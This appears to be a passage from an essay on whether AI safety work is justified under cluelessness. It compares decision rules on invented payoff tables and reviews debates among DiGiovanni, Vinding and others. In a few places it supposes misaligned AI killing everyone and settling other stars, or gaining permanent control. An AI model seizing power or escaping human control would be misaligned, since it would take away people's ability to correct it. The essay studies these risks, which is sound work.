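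The evidence consists mostly of analogies with past regimes, since nobody has yet had AI that could replace a whole army or civil service. One reply is that AI that nobody controls could also take power permanently, with no human able to restrain it. Another is that developers could build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Safety research would then be part of the solution, but that depends on who decides what the systems refuse. Bengio wants AI that respects human safety instructions, but a tyrant could also issue instructions. Researchers can test today whether a model refuses to help plan a coup, but not whether the people who control its successors will keep that rule.

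### Surviving into a bad future

Finally, safety work might preserve a civilisation that might contain more suffering than good. Tarsney finds this worry more compelling than the objection that people can hardly change the odds of survival. Future societies might move between good and bad political systems or moral codes, in which case people could make civilisation last but not keep it good.

Suppose that a future civilisation spends a share g of its time in good conditions, worth +1 per year, and the rest in bad conditions, worth −k. Its average value is

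g − k × (1 − g)

If bad years are as bad as good years are good, the civilisation has to be good more than half the time for its total value to be positive. If bad years are ten times as bad, it has to be good more than about 91 percent of the time. People who think extreme suffering matters much more than happiness will choose a high ratio. Whether the total is positive also depends on which beings count. Tarsney leaves non-human animals out of his estimate for simplicity, and notes that one could argue future humans will make them either better or worse off.

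The best reason for optimism is that most people want to be happy and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, so a more capable civilisation should produce more of what its members want. But much suffering is a side effect of other aims. Animals suffer in the production of cheap meat, for example, though the people who eat it do not want them to. Tarsney also doubts that the good and bad in the future would cancel almost exactly, because that would be an improbable coincidence. This is a fair objection to someone who puts the expected value at zero, but not to a clueless person, who thinks the value may be very far from zero and does not know whether it is positive or negative.

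In Tarsney's example, the grant aims to ensure that the part of the universe people could reach contains an intelligent civilisation. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and then settled other stars might count as one. If it does, preventing that outcome would only change which civilisation exists. A pessimist about humanity cannot assume that human extinction would end suffering, because the AI might create many minds and treat them badly. An optimist has to show that a human future would be better than the AI's, not just better than an empty universe. Nobody has observed either civilisation, and forecasters have no similar cases from which to estimate the difference in value.

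## Which AI safety work each view allows or favours

Someone who cannot tell whether AI safety work does more good than harm may still be permitted to do it. An option is *permissible* if choosing it is not a mistake, *preferred* to another if the reasons favour it over the other, and *required* if every other available option is impermissible. People who recruit or raise money for AI safety usually need the work to be more than permissible, because they ask others to choose it over something else.

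These verdicts differ in the invented AI example once it includes a fourth option, capacity building, which means gaining knowledge, money or institutions for later use. We assume for now that capacity building does a little good on both functions.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work inside a company | +10 | −8 |
| Campaigning for a pause | −8 | +10 |
| Capacity building | +3 | +1 |
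| None of these | 0 | 0 |

### Permission without preference

If capacity building is not available, maximality permits the other three options and ranks none of them above another. A researcher makes no mistake by staying at the company, but she cannot tell a donor that her work is a better use of money than the campaign, or than no project at all. Someone who does nothing likewise cannot claim that holding back is safer. Technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is also permitted but ranked neither above nor below these options if its value could also be positive or negative, as in DiGiovanni's illustrative estimates for AI control.

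Doing nothing becomes impermissible once capacity building is available, because capacity building is better on both functions. Capacity building, company work and the campaign all remain permissible, because company work is better than capacity building on function 1 and the campaign is better than it on function 2.

A funder, unlike a single employee, can divide her money equally between the first two projects. If half the money has half the effect, this split is worth +1 on both functions, as the coin toss between the projects was, and under maximality she should prefer it to funding neither. But if each project's bad outcome were −12 instead of −8, the split would be worth −1 on both functions, and she should prefer to fund neither. Two projects with opposite aims may also reduce each other's effect.

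### Acting on a best estimate

A person with precise credences is nearly always required to choose one particular option. Let w be her credence that function 1 is correct. Company work is then worth 18w − 8, the campaign 10 − 18w, and capacity building 1 + 2w. She must work at the company if w is above about 0.56, campaign if w is below 0.45, and build capacity in between. Two colleagues with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore have opposite duties, and Elga allows that both could be rational.

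The case for research is also strongest under best estimates, as it was for the bednet donor. If w is 0.5 and a study would move it to 0.7 or 0.3, the value of her best option rises from 2 (capacity building) to 4.6 (company work or the campaign).

People who reject the argument for cluelessness at this point still have to re-examine their priorities. DiGiovanni writes in his *Cluelessness* post that anyone who relies on best guesses should look for the work that seems best after accounting for as many speculative considerations as possible. An alignment researcher would then need a view on, for example, the welfare of digital minds and how an AI civilisation would compare with a human one. He acknowledges that several writers have argued that ordinary work on extinction risk passes this test, but he thinks they need to argue this much more carefully.

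### Stricter and graded rules

E-admissibility permits only options that are best on at least one function in the representor. Here it permits company work and the campaign but forbids capacity building, even though that is the only project that does good on both functions. If the representor also contains the function halfway between the two, capacity building becomes permissible, because on that function it is worth 2 and the other two projects are worth 1 each. The verdict therefore depends on whether the person takes seriously intermediate views of AI companies and pauses, or only the two extremes.

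Vinding's midpoint formula favours capacity building over each of the other projects to degree 1/10, and fully over doing nothing. Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, requires capacity building. Neither rule separates company work from the campaign, since their highest and lowest values are the same. How technical research ranks depends only on the two ends of its range. If these were +6 and −2, for example, its midpoint would be 2, the same as capacity building's. Vinding's formula would then rank the two equally, while Γ-maximin would still reject technical research.

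Vinding recommends doing research that improves such comparisons, building up flexible resources, and supporting particular projects in proportion to how well justified they are. The projects he tentatively suggests include making future AI systems reliably cooperative and strengthening the norms and institutions that help powerful actors settle conflicts peacefully.

### Does capacity building escape the problem?

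The verdicts in favour of capacity building all depend on the two plus signs in its row. Bostrom had a reason to expect them, since a civilisation that deliberates wisely will be better placed to find and respond to any important considerations that are still missing. Vinding adds that money and capable people are useful for many aims, so better-informed successors can decide how to use them. He also thinks past reversals have mostly counted against specific large-scale plans, and less often against modest preparation. On his view, unawareness supports capacity building, because much of its value lies in being able to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet.

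DiGiovanni divides capacity building into two kinds. One, high-footprint work, includes building a movement, spreading values and gaining influence over how companies or governments develop AI. He objects that influence takes several forms, including access to advanced AI, power over governments, the ability to spread ideas and protection from catastrophe, and that increasing one may reduce another. Helping the United States win a race to build AI, for example, might strengthen liberal democratic values but also make it more likely that a misaligned system takes over.

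Low-footprint work includes saving money, making a few contacts with similar priorities, and doing research and sharing it selectively. DiGiovanni grants that this could help people find better projects later. But someone who saves might set an example that leads others to miss an urgent opportunity. A person who spends her evenings studying an intervention might come to favour it and do something worse than she otherwise would have. He admits that such worries look like nitpicking, but thinks this is mainly because people give intended effects special weight.

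His main objection is that side effects on irreversible events could outweigh everything else. He gives an example that applies to any intervention. Suppose a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future run by rogue AI to one run by benevolent humans, and 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If G is how much better the benevolent future is than the rogue AI's, and H is how much worse the malevolent one is, the project is worth

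0.10 × G − 0.01 × H

This is negative if H is more than ten times G. A person could be sure of both probabilities and the ranking of the three futures and still not know whether the project does good. Wiser successors could not repair the damage if a permanent tyranny were already in place.

If such effects change the capacity-building row to +3 and −2, maximality no longer ranks capacity-building above doing nothing, and Γ-maximin requires doing nothing. Vinding's formula still favours capacity-building over doing nothing, to degree 0.2, but now ranks company work and the campaign slightly higher.

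In the discussion of his essay, Vinding accepted that capacity building probably has large unintended effects, but argued that these weaken a comparison without making it impossible. He expects the clearest comparisons to be between the strategies that seem best and those that seem worst. He may be right, but donors rarely need help avoiding the worst strategy and instead want to know whether to fund, for example, a research institute or a campaign.

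The objection is strongest against movement building, because warnings about AI do seem to have encouraged some people to build it. It is weaker against private study. Reflecting on an intervention might attach a person to a bad plan, but it might equally save her from one, and it is hard to find a specific reason to expect the first. Her case may be close to simple cluelessness. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum comment sympathetic to imprecise probabilities, makes this point using instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals benefit from the same means, such as knowledge and resources. The commenter suspects that any argument implying that nobody can justify even basic learning exaggerates our ignorance. The suspicion is reasonable, but instrumental convergence shows only that knowledge helps people pursue their own goals, and an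 altruist also needs to know whether other people will use her findings to further hers.

### How much could research achieve?

The value of research also depends on whether cluelessness is curable. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), Ben West asked DiGiovanni whether people would still be clueless about building an AI safety movement if they had a theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies, and it was as good as twentieth-century economics. DiGiovanni suspected they would, because accurate predictions over a few years might not carry over to the far future, and a theory that covered the far future directly would have to compress an enormous number of factors. But he thought the main obstacle was the lack of a good enough theory, and that sufficiently advanced AI might help overcome it. He also guessed that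 people were already getting slightly better at long-run prediction, partly because rapid progress in AI makes it easier to reason about what will drive the future.

West doubted that the past contains as many surprises as DiGiovanni believes. By 2011 Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a hazard, and at a conference in 2015 someone told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, did more harm than good for this reason. The people who built the field may therefore have known about this risk and misjudged it. West also thought that effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of the ideas they discussed in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people knew about the danger only in outline, not the specific ways it would come about, and that such cases still support his argument.

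If West is right that the main considerations are already known, the argument from unawareness loses some force. So does one of Vinding's reasons for saving resources, because money kept for better-informed successors is worth less if they are unlikely to discover anything important.

### The Learning Trap

Another defence of exploratory work is that people discover considerations by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tests this with three computer models. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay, including the argument, simulations and code. dan.pandori chose this line of criticism from several that Claude proposed, directed the work, read the code, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

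In the first model, an agent chooses 500 times between ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth 0. About half the projects are harmful, and the agent gets imperfect feedback on any project it tries. The essay compares several kinds of agent over 300 runs:

| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Precise credences | about 661 |
| Imprecise credences, picks at random among permissible options | about 670 |
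| Imprecise credences, takes the safe option unless a project is better on every function | 0 |
| Picks projects at random without learning | near 0 |

The difference between the first two is too small to matter. The cautious agent never tried a project because its credences were too wide for any to look clearly good, and they stayed wide because it never tried one. The agent that picked freely began with eleven permissible options and ended with one.

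In the second model, the agent no longer gets feedback. It chooses once between two actions whose values are equal and opposite, with no evidence about which is better. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. dan.pandori concedes that the argument for cluelessness is correct in this setting.

The third model concerns a choice between policies. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p the new field is worth 2 per step. Otherwise entering it does harm of c once, after which the agent returns to the familiar field. If T is the number of steps, exploring gains about T in the good case and loses about c in the bad one, so it is worthwhile if

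p × T > (1 − p) × c

If c is 50, exploring is better only when p is above about 84 percent for T = 10, but the threshold falls to 9 percent for T = 500. An agent whose credence ranges from 15 to 90 percent should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, since every credence in that range is above the threshold. The essay concludes that people can be clueless about single acts and still prefer a policy of exploring and adapting, which supports research, capacity building and careful work in new fields.

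DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. People who lack an impartial preference can choose on other moral grounds, so the cautious agent does not represent his view. He also objected that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that could change whether an action does good. The third model depends on discovering all of them, since one visit reveals everything that matters about the new field.

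His other objection is that nobody knows T. At the lowest credence, 0.15, exploring is worthwhile only if T is above about 283. If T might be anywhere from 100 to 500, the worst case for exploring runs from about −27.5 to +32.5, so the agent again has no preference. DiGiovanni added that an infinite horizon would not help, because it would allow unlimited harm as well as unlimited benefit.

Another assumption of the model is that a mistake does harm only once. If a mistake instead made every later step worse by 1, as a permanent loss of control over AI might, exploring would gain T with probability p and lose T with probability 1 − p. It would then be worthwhile only if p were above 50 percent, however long the horizon. The simulation therefore supports experiments from which people can recover, such as testing a safety technique on an AI model that nobody else can use. It gives much less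 support to founding a new AI company to learn how to make AI safe.

dan.pandori replied that the disagreement was mainly factual, about how clueless people are and how easily they can become less so. He asked what DiGiovanni could observe tomorrow that would persuade him that long-run consequences are knowable.

### People alive now

The case for AI safety work need not depend on the far future. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, safety work may affect people alive now. The date is uncertain, but in the tournament on existential risk both specialists and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.

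If such systems could kill everyone, very small changes in risk would matter even to someone who cares only about people alive today. At GiveWell's 2018 estimate of about $4,480 per life, $1 million spent on bednets saves about 220 children. With eight billion people alive, a safety grant of the same size would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one in 36 million. The grant's expected benefit falls in proportion to the chance that advanced AI arrives within a few years. If that chance is 20 percent instead of 50, the grant does 60 percent less good, though a large enough reduction in risk could offset this.

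A reader made this point about Kollin and colleagues' bracketing theory, noting that AI might soon kill the people who receive the bednets. Someone replied that a specific safety project would have to reduce the risk from AI in expectation, and would also have to do more than the alternatives for the beings who remain in the comparison. The respondent was sceptical about the first condition, and added that even a project that met it might do less good than the best work on animal welfare.

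Invented figures show how much the first condition matters. Suppose that on every reasonable function, a $1 million grant reduces the chance of extinction by between one in ten million and one in a million, and so saves between 800 and 8,000 living people in expectation, compared with 220 for bednets. If the donor is clueless only about future generations, both versions of bracketing favour the grant. But if the grant might instead raise the risk by one in a million, its expected effect on living people ranges from 8,000 lives lost to 8,000 saved. It is then unclear which donation is better for most living people, but the nets are clearly better for the children they would save, so bracketing favours the nets. The early arrival of advanced AI would allow bracketing to count the benefits of safety work to living people, but it would not show that a particular project has such benefits.

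Projects are most likely to meet the condition if people can check their immediate effects, as with testing systems before release, monitoring AI agents and protecting models from theft. Technical research meets it more easily if it fixes a known fault in systems that companies already use than if it might matter only for much later systems. But a successful test may still give a company false confidence.

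A pause is harder to judge on this basis. It gives people time to reduce the danger, but if advanced AI would cure diseases and slow ageing, a delay also means that some people alive today would die before it could help them. By the rough calculation based on Bostrom's recent paper, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by up to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile for people alive today. The effect of safety work inside a company is also uncertain, because it may make AI systems safer but also speed up their arrival. Capacity building helps living people only if it produces results in time. A three-month course for people who test AI systems might do so, while a university department that needs ten years to train its first professors probably would not.

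Kollin and colleagues also suspect that their bracketing rule may fail to recommend gathering information even when doing so seems obviously right. A commenter on the theory worried that people who bracket would keep to familiar problems and never learn about the ones they set aside, much like the cautious agent in the simulation. Another commenter suggested a partial solution. If a study might harm one group in unclear ways but would give a different group useful information, a person can set the first group aside and count the benefit to the second. If the same people face both effects, the information has to be valuable enough to outweigh the worst harm on any reasonable function. This requirement is a serious obstacle for research on dangerous AI capabilities, which could protect or endanger everyone alive.

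### Reasons other than the impartial good

A person without an impartial preference can still have strong moral reasons, such as a duty not to impose grave risks on people who have not agreed to them. This duty gives employees a reason to refuse to release a system they believe could kill many people, whatever the long-run effects, and gives companies a reason to pay for safety research on their own products. It gives an outside donor less reason to act, because a duty not to endanger people is different from a duty to stop others from endangering them. The duty also has to be limited to serious and foreseeable risks, because otherwise, as Mogensen and MacAskill pointed out, it would forbid nearly everything.

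Honesty affects how people work more than which work they choose. Someone who tests AI systems should report results that embarrass the company, and a campaigner should not claim more certainty than she has. Honesty also applies to motives. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* post contrasts a person who has weighed the consequences of AI safety work with one who does it because nobody has offered anything better. They may behave the same way, but he thinks the second will be more open to a better idea if she admits her reason.

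Special obligations give some people more reason to work on AI safety than others. An engineer who knows about a flaw in her company's model has a responsibility that a stranger lacks. Parents have a reason to care about dangers their children may face within a few years, but most parents can do more for their children at home than by trying to change the course of AI.

DiGiovanni combines such reasons with bracketing across moral views. He thinks this probably favours near-term causes for someone choosing a career, because a career in long-term work means giving up much foreseeable good. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needed strategic advice, he would give whatever advice is best according to the longtermist views he still gives some weight, because thinking about it sacrifices little by near-term standards. So a person could be required to do AI safety work in one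 situation even if it isn't the right career for them.

### The verdicts compared

| View | Technical alignment research | Campaigning for a pause | Safety work inside an AI company | Research and capacity building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Required if it has the highest expected value | Required if it has the highest expected value | Required if it has the highest expected value, allowing for who would replace her | Required if it has the highest expected value, as when a study could change her choice |
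| Maximality | Permissible, but not preferred to doing nothing if it might do harm | Same | Same | Permissible; preferred to doing nothing only if it does good on every function |
| E-admissibility | Permissible if best on some function | Same | Same | Impermissible if some other option beats it on each function |
| Vinding's degrees | Preferred to a degree that depends on its range of values | Same | Same | Usually preferred, according to Vinding; DiGiovanni doubts that the degree has a clear sign |
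| Bracketing | Preferred to doing nothing if it clearly protects people alive now | Unclear, since delay may help or harm them | Unclear, if it also speeds up AI | Preferred only if it clearly helps someone, probably soon |

No major funder of AI safety work appears to have announced that it changed its grants because of cluelessness, and no well-known researcher appears to have left the field over it. Benton and Bengio urge a move away from the leading AI companies because of commercial pressure and the race between developers. When EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund and started one for transformative AI, the old fund's managers explained that they were stepping back from the work and that donors had trusted them in particular.

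Macroscopic Ventures came closest to changing course. The announcement of its essay competition said that entries could in principle influence what it funds, though the bar was high, and that it would consider paying strong entrants to continue their research. But Aldred and Tremlett reported that the essays did not significantly change the minds of the judges, one of whom directs Macroscopic's grants.

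We can't infer much from this lack of change. Some funders may have rejected the argument for cluelessness, and others may never have considered it. A funder who accepted both the argument and maximality could also keep making the same grants, because maximality would permit them along with many others.
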